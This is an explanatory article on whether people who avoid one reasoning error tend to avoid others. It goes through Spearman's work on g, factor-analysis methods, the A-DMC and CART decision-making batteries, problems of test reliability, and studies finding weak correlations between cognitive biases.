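# Is there a general factor of rational decision-making, as there is of intelligence?

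## What is a general factor, and what would one for rationality be?

Rational decision-making roughly means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether people who do this well in one area, such as handling money, also tend to do it well in others, such as judging evidence, health risks and plans. If they do, a single score could summarise a person's rationality much as IQ summarises performance on mental tests, but if these skills are separate, an overall score would be a poor guide to any of them.

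The question grew out of research that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. They showed that people systematically depart from the rules of probability and consistent choice. Psychologists call such a departure a cognitive bias. Later work found that some people are more prone to these errors than others. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014), who did some of that work, called for tests of a "rationality quotient" alongside IQ tests. The comparison with IQ is natural because intelligence researchers asked the same question about mental abilities more than a century ago and found a clear pattern.

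### Spearman's discovery

Charles Spearman first reported the pattern in *General Intelligence* (1904). He tested how finely 24 children at a village school could tell apart two tones, two lights and two weights, then compared the results with how three people graded the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of .38. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high scores on one measure go with neither high nor low scores on the other.)

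He found a stronger version at a preparatory school for boys, where he compared rank in four school subjects with musical ability and pitch discrimination. Practice improves pitch discrimination, so he included only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | | |
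| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 |

Boys who ranked high in Classics tended to rank high in everything else, even in telling two musical notes apart. Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different ability tests all correlate positively.

Spearman also saw that measurement error makes two tests correlate less than the abilities behind them do. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that is not measurement error. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target, so the corrected correlation between their hits should have been 1. The observed correlation was .52. The man's own rounds correlated .74 with one another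 and the woman's .36, and these figures served as the reliabilities. Dividing .52 by the square root of .74 × .36 gives 1.00, as expected.

Spearman applied the same reasoning to the village children and calculated that what the gradings of intelligence had in common coincided completely with what the three senses had in common. He concluded that different mental activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". This function became known as g, the general factor in batteries of mental ability tests, and IQ scores are estimates of it.

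Spearman's evidence was thin by modern standards. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, notes that the samples were very small, and that later psychologists, including Louis Thurstone, showed that tests also cluster into narrower groups. His own data showed some sign of this. The ability shared by two Latin exercises correlated only .86 with the ability shared by two French exercises, so each language had something of its own. The positive manifold has held up far better than his claim that only the general factor connects different abilities.

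### How a factor comes out of a table of correlations

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for part of the correlations among many different tests. To see how researchers extract one, suppose that scores on three tests, A, B and C, correlate .48 for A and B, .40 for A and C, and .30 for B and C.

The one-factor model assumes that each person has some standing on one unmeasured dimension and that every test reflects this dimension to some degree. It also assumes that whatever else goes into a test, such as a special knack or plain error, is unconnected with whatever else goes into the others. Under these assumptions the correlation between two tests equals the product of their factor loadings, where a factor loading is the correlation between a test and the factor. Writing a, b and c for the three loadings gives:

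- a × b = .48
- a × c = .40
- b × c = .30

Multiplying .48 by .40 and dividing by .30 cancels b and c and leaves a² = .64, so a = .8. Then b = .48 / .8 = .6 and c = .40 / .8 = .5. The loadings of B and C multiply to .30, as they should.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of scores from person to person) that the factor explains. Here the shares are 64%, 36% and 25%, which average 42%. The other 58% is specific to the individual tests. Among people with the same level of the factor, scores on A would not help predict scores on B.

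Fitting a single factor to three tests proves little, because there are three equations and three unknowns, and almost any three positive correlations will yield a solution. A real check needs at least four tests, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. If a single factor lies behind all four, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives the same product for every split. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the products are .53, .52 and .47, which are close but not equal. For larger sets of tests, modern software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations.

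Some researchers instead report the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of their total variance as possible. It includes some of the variance specific to each test, so it accounts for a larger share than the general factor does. For tests A, B and C, the component accounts for about 60% of the variance and the factor for 42%. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same method.

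### What modern batteries find

Typical correlations among ability tests are lower than the ones Spearman found in his preparatory school. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports correlations between .30 and .41, ignoring sign, among four cognitive tests taken by thousands of British volunteers. The general factor accounted for 40% of the variance and the first principal component for 55%.

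Those figures are typical. The American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed correlation tables from more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some by researchers who had denied that a general factor existed. The tests correlated positively in every study, and a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) covers 97 samples with 52,340 people in all. A single factor emerged directly in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged that had one factor in common. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average.

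The manifold is less consistent among individual test items, where *g versus c* points out that correlations are often low, zero or even negative in some cases. A few such correlations do not rule out a general factor of intelligence, and it would be unfair to hold rationality to a stricter standard.

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that g was a necessary outcome of the method used to extract it, which Deary and colleagues call incorrect. There is some truth in Gould's argument, since a table that contains only positive correlations will always yield a first component on which every test loads positively. But the method doesn't make the correlations positive. Deary and colleagues also say that when a large sample takes two different, diverse batteries of tests, the two resulting g factors correlate highly, which the method doesn't guarantee. A rationality factor, meaning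 a general factor extracted from tests of rational judgment and choice, ought to meet the same standard, so two different sets of tests should rank people in much the same order.

### Latent variables and bifactor models

A factor is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers do not observe directly but infer from patterns in what they do observe. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that most models of intelligence treat g as a cause of test scores. But a latent variable can also be a consequence of the scores, as an average is, and psychologists still dispute which is true of g.

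One factor is rarely enough to reproduce a table of correlations, because similar tests correlate with one another more than a single factor predicts. A common remedy is the bifactor model, in which each test reflects a general factor and a narrower factor shared by only some of the tests. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the model with a widely used adult IQ battery of 15 subtests. All 15 load on the general factor, and there are separate group factors for the verbal, perception, working memory and processing speed subtests. The model keeps the general factor and the group factors uncorrelated, so each test's variance divides into a general part, a group part and a remainder.

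Suppose, for illustration, that every test loads .6 on the general factor and .5 on its group factor. The general factor then explains 36% of each test's variance and the group factor 25%. The remaining 39% comes from measurement error and whatever is specific to that test. Two verbal tests correlate .36 + .25 = .61, while a verbal test and a speed test correlate only .36 because they share only the general factor.

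This matters for rationality because a battery of tests may contain several puzzles of one kind, such as probability puzzles, which could correlate strongly because of a narrow factor for probability alone. Evidence for a general factor has to come from the weaker correlations between tests of different kinds.

But a model can fit the data well without being true. Kan and colleagues report that the bifactor model fits intelligence data better than its main rival in more than 90% of direct comparisons. The rival is a higher-order model, in which g affects test scores only through narrower abilities. But when they simulated test scores from a network of abilities that influence one another directly, with no common factor, the results were consistent with those published comparisons.

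### Two kinds of rationality

Stanovich and West distinguish epistemic from instrumental rationality. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs in proportion to the available evidence. People fall short of it when they are overconfident in what they know, or when they judge evidence more favourably because it supports their own side. Instrumental rationality is acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs. Typical failures are choosing differently when the same options are reworded, and giving short-term rewards more weight than one's long-term wellbeing warrants.

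A person can form beliefs rationally but act irrationally, or the reverse. A smoker may hold accurate beliefs about lung cancer, want above all to live to old age, and still smoke. Someone else may conclude on poor evidence that a quack remedy works and then buy it. The purchase makes sense given that belief. A general factor covering both kinds of rationality would therefore be a substantial discovery, because the definitions don't imply that people who form beliefs well also choose well.

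Stanovich and West also use "instrumental rationality" in a looser sense, to mean achieving one's life goals by the best available means. Test designers usually need a definition that lets them mark answers right or wrong. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes rationality as the disposition and ability to think analytically so as to follow the laws of probability or maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Following such rules does not guarantee good results, and a reckless investor can still get rich, so a person's record in life is at best a noisy sign of how well that person decides.

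Stanovich and West advocated a rationality quotient but did not expect rationality to be one thing. They called it "multifarious" and doubted that any single type of question could measure it the way abstract pattern puzzles measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. Their proposal does not depend on a general factor, because scores on different tests can be added into a total, as in a decathlon, whether or not they are correlated. A general factor would mean that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

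### Three separate claims

The claim that there is a general factor of rationality can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

A general factor of rationality implies, among other things, that scores on rationality tests correlate with each other. Ability tests provide a benchmark for how strongly. When the correlations in a battery are all about equal, the share of variance that a general factor explains is about the same number. Correlations near .40 therefore give a factor that explains about 40%, and correlations near .10 give one that explains about 10%, which would barely count as a general factor. Unreliable tests lower the observed correlations. If two tests each have a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .40 shows up as .20, so weak correlations may reflect poor tests rather than separate skills. The evidence differs with the tests researchers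 chose, as *Individual differences in decision-making* describes. Work with one established battery of decision tasks has favoured a single factor, while work with tasks built to provoke cognitive biases has challenged it.

A different claim is that what the tests share is distinct from intelligence. Two rationality tests might correlate merely because clever people do well on both. Spearman's 1904 paper gives a formula for removing the influence of a third variable from a correlation. If the two tests correlate .30 with each other and .50 each with intelligence, holding intelligence constant reduces the .30 to about .07, and almost nothing remains for a rationality factor to explain. If they correlate only .30 with intelligence, the corrected figure is .23, and most of the connection remains. Stanovich and West put the correlation with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35 for tests of probabilistic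 and scientific reasoning. Correlations that low allow for something distinct from intelligence but do not show that it is a single factor.

The claim closest to the ordinary question is that competence at one real goal, such as managing money, predicts competence at others, such as staying healthy or finishing what one has planned. Test scores could correlate strongly without this being true, because real decisions also depend on knowledge of the particular field, opportunity and how much a person cares about the goal. Conversely, success at work and good health should go together to some extent even if there is no rationality factor, because intelligence predicts both. Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of 15 IQ points in youth goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death up to several decades later, and that intelligence is among the best predictors of performance at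 work. Income could produce the same link, since money buys both financial security and medical care.

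## How is a person's rationality tested?

Researchers test rationality by giving people problems and marking the answers against a normative standard, a set of rules, such as the laws of probability, that defines which answers count as rational. Some problems have one correct answer. In others, any single answer is acceptable, and researchers check whether two answers from the same person contradict each other. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) and the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) each combine many such problems.

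### What the problems look like

The best-known problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Kahneman and Tversky's Linda problem tests whether people's judgments follow a law of probability. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about social justice. They then judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Many choose the feminist bank teller, because it sounds more like her. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more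 probable.

Base-rate problems combine a statistic about a group with a description of one member. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) used one about a study with 4 men and 996 women. Dominique, a participant picked at random, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and spends Friday nights out with friends, loud music and beer. Test-takers had to estimate the probability that Dominique is a man. The base rate, or proportion of men in the group, is 0.4%, and Berthet counted any higher answer as biased.

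That rule is severe. Suppose the description fits men ten times as often as women. Each man then gets ten times the weight of each woman, so the correct probability that Dominique is a man is 40 in 1,036, or about 4%. Someone who worked this out would get the same mark as someone who ignored the statistic and said 90%. The CART is scored more leniently, mainly on whether an answer has the right size or direction, according to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a blogger's summary of the book that introduced the test.

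Framing problems present one choice in two wordings. *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from the A-DMC. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Option A saves 200 of them for certain, and option B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Elsewhere the test describes the same options in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die under option A. Each time, the test-taker marks a preference from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B).

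People tend to prefer the certain option when the wording describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths. Neither preference is wrong in itself, but the outcomes are identical under both wordings, so a person's two ratings should match. Someone who marks 2 and later 5 has a gap of 3, while someone who marks 5 both times has a gap of 0.

Sunk-cost problems describe money or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. In *Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) give an example from their A-DMC. You are buying a $200 gold ring in instalments and have paid $100. A new shop across the street is now selling the same ring for $90, and the old shop won't refund your money. The test-taker marks a number from 1 (most likely to continue paying at the old shop) to 6 (most likely to buy from the new one). A 6 earns the best score, because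 the first $100 is gone either way and the ring now costs another $100 at the old shop or $90 at the new one.

### The A-DMC

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues adapted the A-DMC from a battery that Parker and Fischhoff had designed for adolescents. The A-DMC's six tasks are meant to cover the main steps in a decision: judging how likely the outcomes are, judging how much they matter, combining these judgments into a choice, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

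| Task | What the test-taker does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rates 14 options, each in a positive and a negative wording | Giving both wordings similar ratings |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Rates what to do in 10 situations like that of the ring | Ignoring what is already spent |
| Applying decision rules | Picks a product by following a stated rule | Picking the product that fits the rule |
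| Consistency in risk perception | Estimates the chances of events within one year and within five | Estimates that obey the laws of probability |
| Recognising social norms | States whether 16 undesirable acts are sometimes OK, and guesses how many people would agree | Guesses that rank the acts as the group's own answers do |
| Under/overconfidence | Answers 34 true-or-false questions and states a confidence in each answer | Average confidence close to the percentage correct |

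In one decision-rule item, five equally priced DVD players are rated on picture, sound, programming options and reliability. Lisa wants the player with the highest average rating. The answer is E, whose ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 4 average 3.5; the next best, C, averages 3.25. Since test-takers are given Lisa's rule, the item measures whether they can apply a rule, not whether they would choose a sensible one.

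Two of the tasks reward people for being consistent or well calibrated, whether or not they know much. Someone who puts the chance of a car accident at 30% within one year and 20% within five contradicts themselves and loses marks. Someone who greatly overestimates every risk can still get full marks if the estimates are consistent. A person who guesses at all 34 knowledge questions, reports 50% confidence each time and gets half right has a perfect confidence score.

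In the social norms task, unlike the others, the correct answers depend on who else takes the test and on the country. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* reports that researchers in Sweden dropped 6 of the 16 acts as inappropriate there.

Researchers convert a person's six A-DMC task scores to a common scale and average them to get an overall score, so each task counts equally, however well it measures people. The adolescent battery had a seventh task, which the designers dropped from the adult version because people's scores on it varied too much between sittings.

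### The CART

Stanovich, West and Toplak, in *The Rationality Quotient*, presented a much broader test in 2016. Its 20 scored subtests fall into five groups.

| Group | Subtests |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Probabilistic and statistical reasoning, scientific reasoning |
| Resisting the easy answer (direct measures) | Reflection versus intuition, syllogisms, ratio bias, disjunctive reasoning |
| Resisting the easy answer (indirect measures) | Framing, anchoring, preference anomalies, argument evaluation, knowledge calibration, temporal discounting |
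| Useful knowledge | Probabilistic numeracy, financial literacy and economic knowledge, sensitivity to expected value, risk knowledge |
| Harmful beliefs | Superstitious thinking, antiscience attitudes, conspiracy beliefs, dysfunctional personal beliefs |

Ratio bias is the tendency to prefer, for example, 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is larger than 1. Disjunctive reasoning means working through every possibility when a fact is missing. Anchoring is letting an irrelevant number pull one's estimate towards it, and temporal discounting is preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The argument evaluation subtest measures how much people's prior opinions affect their ratings of an argument's quality.

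The battery also has four questionnaires on thinking dispositions, which are habits of thought such as how readily a person weighs contrary evidence. They don't count towards the total. Stanovich told Visser in *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2016) that 16 of the 20 scored subtests measure performance, which people can't fake. The other four, on harmful beliefs, rely on self-reports.

Each subtest is worth a set number of points, which are added to give the total score. The two reasoning subtests are worth 38 points together, 18 for probability and statistics and 20 for scientific reasoning. *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) lists maximum raw scores of only 6 for disjunctive reasoning and 9 for numeracy. The maximum raw score for conspiracy beliefs is 144, but those points can't be added directly to the total, because Stanovich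 reports that leaving out all four belief subtests barely changes the differences between people's totals.

The more the subtests differ in how they rank people, the more a person's rationality score depends on how many points the designers gave each subtest.

The full test takes up to three hours, and an 11-subtest short form takes just under two. Even the short form seems to be a strain. Tillema and colleagues gave a Dutch translation of it, plus a questionnaire on open-mindedness, to 185 first-year engineering students, who had two and a half hours. On average, 20% of the answers to each item were missing, with more missing later in the test. The students also found the repeated similar items tedious. Scores on the later subtests may therefore partly reflect patience.

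The CART omits several things that people might consider part of rationality. Scattered Thoughts reports that Stanovich and colleagues left out tasks that needed several sessions and tasks whose correct answers were in dispute, such as those on unrealistic optimism. They also omitted social norms, which are not part of their theory of rational thought. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, notes that the CART does not test for the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people. Makay also lists myside bias as missing, but the argument evaluation subtest measures it.

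Some subtests also depend on the country where they are given. Makay gives financial literacy and risk knowledge as examples, and Tillema and colleagues had to replace 11 of the 24 conspiracy items for Dutch students, including one about fluoride in drinking water. The test has no norms, which would show how a score compares with those of the general population. Stanovich described it as ready for use in research but a proof of concept for practical purposes.

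The designers want to know how people typically think when nothing warns them to be careful. The blogger at Scattered Thoughts objects that anyone with the relevant education can easily tell what most of the questions are testing. Someone who can apply a rule of probability to an obvious test question may not notice when a real situation calls for it. This is one reader's impression, but the objection applies to most tests of this kind, including the A-DMC.

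### Why a good experiment can be a poor test

Psychologists devised most of these problems to show that people in general make a particular error, not to rank individuals by how prone they are to it.

Many of the original experiments could not score individuals. Researchers described the disease problem to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths, then compared the groups' choices. A person who saw only one wording and chose the certain option may have been swayed by the wording or may just dislike gambles. To score individuals, researchers have to give each person both versions, usually far apart in the questionnaire or a week apart.

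People who see both versions may notice the link and try to be consistent. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, report that framing effects are consistently weaker when the same people see both wordings. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, note that other studies have not always found this. Some biases, such as the status quo bias (a preference for whatever is already in place), are harder to adapt. Researchers typically demonstrate this bias by telling only one group which option is the current one, and people who answer both versions may be influenced by the first. Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment that found the bias when the same people faced both situations, but between 65% and 92% of the decisions were consistent, probably because one situation came straight after the other.

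A strong average effect can also hide the differences between people. Suppose that changing the wording shifts nearly everyone's rating by about 2 points, with the least affected person shifting by 1.8 and the most affected by 2.2. An experiment will detect the effect easily, but a test must rank people by differences of at most 0.4 points, which the ordinary variation in how someone fills in a six-point scale will obscure.

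A single question is also an unreliable test, because a person can get it right by luck. A guess succeeds half the time on a question with two options, but almost never on an open question. A score that combines many single questions can still be unreliable. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test agree with one another. Berthet cites a composite of 15 classic bias problems with an alpha of only .48.

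To improve on earlier tests, Aczel and colleagues wrote two versions of a survey with one problem for each of 13 biases. They set every problem in a business context and gave every question four options, so that a guess always had a 25% chance of being right. The 1,279 participants, mostly Hungarian university students, each took one version. The two versions had low reliabilities, .37 and .23. Different problems meant to measure the same bias were also not interchangeable, and a second study with the original problems gave a similar result.

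The scoring can be wrong. In one item that Aczel and colleagues criticise, a slot machine pays out about 1 time in 10 and a player has just won three times in a row. Researchers use the item to detect the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck makes the opposite result more likely. People who say that her chances are now below 1 in 10 commit that fallacy. Those who say her chances are above 1 in 10 commit the opposite error, but the scorers gave both groups zero. This does little harm to a total for all errors, since both answers are wrong, but it does more harm in a study of whether the gambler's fallacy is correlated with some other bias.

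Difference scores, such as the gap between two framing ratings, are less reliable than the ratings themselves, because subtraction removes what the ratings have in common, such as a general liking for gambles, but leaves all the error. For example, if two ratings each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .80, then .20 of each variance is error. If the ratings correlate .60, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × .60 = .80. The two error variances add up to .40, which is half of that, so the difference has a reliability of .50.

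Researchers also disagree about how to score the difference between a person's answers to the two framings. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues ignored its sign when scoring the A-DMC, so a gap in either direction counts against a person. Berthet prefers to keep the sign, because the theory of framing predicts that people gamble more when the wording is about losses. Someone who answers carelessly can look highly susceptible to framing under the A-DMC's method but unbiased under Berthet's, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The A-DMC's method seems better for measuring consistency, and Berthet's for measuring a particular bias.

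### How reliable the scores are

Berthet and de Gardelle searched for studies that measured cognitive biases in individuals and found 108, with a total of 58,808 participants. The studies covered 41 biases, but 56 of them looked at only one bias each, so those 56 can't show whether people prone to one bias tend to be prone to others. Eleven biases had been measured only with single items. They found no attempt to measure individual differences in the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's plans will take.

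Only 14 of the 78 studies that used tasks with several items reported how reliable the scores were. Berthet and de Gardelle conclude that reliability is most often above .70, the usual minimum standard, though only a little over half of the estimates in their table reach it. They caution that the figures might be inflated, because studies with good results are more likely to be published.

Reliability varies greatly between biases. Seven of the eight reliability estimates for ordinary base-rate problems are at least .70, as are eight of the ten for overconfidence, but only three of the nine for framing and one of the seven for sunk costs.

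Framing and sunk costs are also two of the A-DMC's six tasks. The framing task's reliability was .30 in the adolescent battery and .62 in the A-DMC, and the sunk-cost task's was .03 and .54. The A-DMC has 14 framing pairs where the adolescent battery had 5, and 10 sunk-cost problems where it had 2. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also replaced the either/or choice in the framing task with a six-point scale.

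A standard formula that goes back to Spearman can be used to estimate how much the extra items helped. If a test has reliability r and researchers make it n times as long with similar items, the new reliability is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The formula predicts .55 for framing, so length accounts for most of the improvement. It predicts only .13 for sunk costs, so the new items must have been better, or the adults' answers more consistent. An estimate from two items is also very rough.

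The CART does somewhat better. Stanovich reports a median reliability of .73 for its subtests, though four were under .60, and .86 for the total. He regards moderate figures as natural because each subtest mixes different skills and knowledge. Tillema and colleagues checked whether the items within a subtest measure a single thing, which alpha doesn't reveal. Of 12 subtests, two formed a single scale, three had some items that did, and seven had none. Their sample was small and many answers were missing, so these results may be too pessimistic.

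### What unreliability does to a correlation

Spearman's correction for measurement error also works in reverse, and then shows how far low reliability shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root except by chance. For the adolescent tasks, the square root is √(.30 × .03), or about .09. Even if resistance to framing and resistance to sunk costs were exactly the same ability, the scores would look almost unrelated. The table also gives the figures for the adult tasks and for two CART subtests of median reliability, and shows what correlation to expect in the scores if the true correlation were .40.

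| Pair of tests | Reliabilities | Highest expected correlation | How a true .40 appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and sunk costs, adolescent battery | .30 and .03 | .09 | .04 |
| Framing and sunk costs, A-DMC | .62 and .54 | .58 | .23 |
| Two median CART subtests | .73 and .73 | .73 | .29 |

Alpha may be the wrong measure of reliability for a task that mixes several skills, because it treats real differences between the skills as error. Reliability can also be measured by giving the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Only two of the studies that Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed did this. One was the original A-DMC study, which found reliabilities of .62 and .54 by alpha and .58 and .61 by retesting. Retesting therefore gives almost the same highest expected correlation, .59.

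Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliability afterwards, but the correction magnifies chance error too. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation is typically off by about .10. Dividing by .58 increases that error to about .17, which is tolerable, but dividing by .09 increases it to more than 1, which makes the corrected figure uninformative.

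## Do people who avoid one reasoning error avoid others?

People who avoid one reasoning error are slightly more likely to avoid others. Those who score well on one of the A-DMC's tasks tend to score slightly better on the rest, and a single factor explains about a fifth of the variance. Correlations between tests of different cognitive biases are mostly close to zero, and researchers who try to group the biases disagree about how many groups there are and which biases belong together.

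### One factor in the decision-making batteries

The best evidence for a single factor comes from the A-DMC and the adolescent battery that preceded it. In 2005 Parker and Fischhoff reported on 110 young men who had taken seven decision tasks at 19. The men came from an American project, the Center for Education and Drug Abuse Research, which had recruited children aged 9 to 13, some of whose fathers had a substance use disorder. One task proved unreliable, but scores on the other six were correlated, and a factor analysis produced a strong first factor. In 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave the A-DMC to 360 adults from varied backgrounds and again found positive correlations and a common factor.

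Both analyses also produced other factors. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* that these had no clear interpretation because there were few tasks and some tasks loaded on more than one factor.

In the 2018 study, Parker and colleagues tested the single factor more strictly by specifying one factor in advance and checking how well it could reproduce the correlations. By then another 416 people in the project had taken the adolescent battery at 19, and 214 had taken the A-DMC at 30. The table gives the factor loadings, along with the correlation between youth and adult scores for the 146 people who took both batteries.

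| Task | Loading at 19 | Loading at 30 | Correlation between 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | .75 | .84 | .55 |
| Under/overconfidence | .49 | .17 | −.03 |
| Recognising social norms | .40 | .27 | .29 |
| Consistency in risk perception | .36 | .36 | .07 |
| Resistance to framing | .30 | .40 | .17 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | −.09 | .31 | .18 |

All the loadings are positive except the one for sunk costs at age 19, which was too small to distinguish from zero and came from a two-item task with a reliability of .13. The factor explains 20% of the variance at both ages, calculated as the average of the squared loadings. The average correlation between tasks was .13 at 19 and .15 at 30.

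The single factor fitted both sets of data well, but a good fit is easy to get when correlations are low. A test of fit checks whether the correlations left after removing the factor are larger than chance would produce. With 214 people, a leftover correlation has to reach about .13 to be statistically significant, and the original correlations averaged only .15.

The factor also mostly reflects one task, applying decision rules. At age 30, it explains 71% of the variance in that task (a loading of .84, squared), and the task's reliability was .67. At 19, the figures are 56% and .58. The loadings are rough estimates, but at both ages the factor accounts for practically all of the task's reliable variance. It explains only 13% of the variance in the other five tasks at 19 and 10% at 30, and the loadings imply that those five correlate with one another at less than .10 on average.

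The decision-rules items, which state the rule to follow, resemble the reasoning problems in an intelligence test more than they resemble a hard choice. Rönnlund, Del Missier and colleagues (2019), in *The Fatalistic Decision Maker*, gave four of the A-DMC tasks to 346 Swedes aged 60 to 90. Scores on the decision-rules task correlated .39 with a test from a standard IQ battery that involves arranging blocks to match a pattern, .33 with the social norms task, .23 with framing and .15 with sunk costs. The other three decision tasks correlated with one another at .18, .08 and .00.

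### The same people eleven years later

For the 146 people who took both batteries, overall scores at 19 correlated .50 with overall scores at 30. Holding two measures of cognitive ability constant (vocabulary, and a composite of reasoning and self-control tests) reduced the correlation to .33. The correlation was .35 when the test of applying decision rules was left out of both totals. These correlations are substantial for an eleven-year gap, especially since the two batteries use different items, and they show that the tests measure something lasting about people.

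Stable total scores don't show that decision-making skill is a single ability. Someone who is consistently good at following rules and poor at ignoring sunk costs will have a stable total even if the two skills are unrelated. The correlations for individual tasks suggest that much of the stability came from applying decision rules and, to a lesser extent, recognising social norms. Parker and colleagues point out that these two tasks may also have changed least between the batteries.

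Scoring can hide stable traits, as the confidence task shows. The percentage of questions that people answered correctly at 19 correlated .45 with the percentage at 30, and their average confidence correlated .54 between the two ages. But the task's score is the difference between average confidence and percentage correct, and that difference correlated only −.03. People whose confidence matched their knowledge at 19 were no more likely than others to have a good match at 30.

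### A general factor among puzzles of one kind

Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, gave 299 people four subtests, covering cognitive reflection (such as the bat-and-ball problem), belief bias, ratio bias and disjunctive reasoning. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Their bifactor analysis supported a general factor alongside narrower factors for the separate subtests.

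This is evidence that people who resist one kind of tempting wrong answer tend to resist others. But all four subtests closely match one group in the CART, the direct measures of resisting the easy answer. In each, an answer comes quickly to mind, and a little work shows that it is wrong. A wider battery might show that what these subtests share is one group factor among several. The study therefore does not show whether people who solve such puzzles also have well-calibrated confidence, ignore sunk costs or judge evidence fairly.

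### Biases measured one at a time

Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tried to measure seven biases well enough for the correlations between them to be meaningful. They tested 243 undergraduates for anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect.

Berthet, who later reused their procedures, describes some of them. In the anchoring task, people estimate a quantity, such as the number of babies born in France each day. The computer multiplies this estimate by a preset figure between 0.2 and 1.8 to produce an anchor, asks whether the true number is higher or lower than the anchor, and then asks for a second estimate. Someone who first answers 1,000, sees an anchor of 1,800 and then answers 1,200 has moved a quarter of the way to the anchor and scores 0.25.

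In the hindsight task, people pick the odd word out of four and rate their confidence. Later they learn whether they were right and try to recall the rating. They show hindsight bias if they were right and recall a higher rating than they gave, or were wrong and recall a lower one. In the outcome bias task, people rate the quality of ten decisions, then rate them again a week later after reading that the decisions turned out differently.

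Every task produced the expected bias on average, and all the scores except those for hindsight bias had reliabilities above .70. Yet the correlations between biases were all below .20. With reliabilities of .70, a true correlation of .40 would have appeared as .28, so the true correlations were probably below .30, and some well below. Factor analysis gave two factors, but Teovanovic and colleagues doubted that these were robust. The researchers concluded that most of what each task reliably measures is unique to that task, and that a one-factor model of rational behaviour is not plausible.

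The study's main strength is that it rules out measurement error as the main explanation for the low correlations between biases. Teovanović argued in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a summary for a philosophy blog, that the items measuring each bias agreed well enough with one another for such error not to have played a major role. He also thought the low correlations unsurprising, since different biases arise in different environments and there was little reason to expect them all to depend on the same capacities and habits.

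Berthet tested 157 French psychology students on the same seven biases plus framing, using fewer items. Of the 28 correlations between biases, the highest was .22, ten were negative, and the average was .04. Two factors accounted for 22% of the variance, but framing was the only bias that loaded on the first, so it was hardly a shared factor. Hindsight, anchoring, outcome and belief bias loaded on the second. The data narrowly failed a standard check of suitability for factor analysis, and Berthet kept two factors because earlier studies had found two.

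Most of these scores were too unreliable to support firm conclusions. Their average reliability was .39, so a true correlation of .40 would have appeared as roughly .16. That is still four times the average correlation Berthet found.

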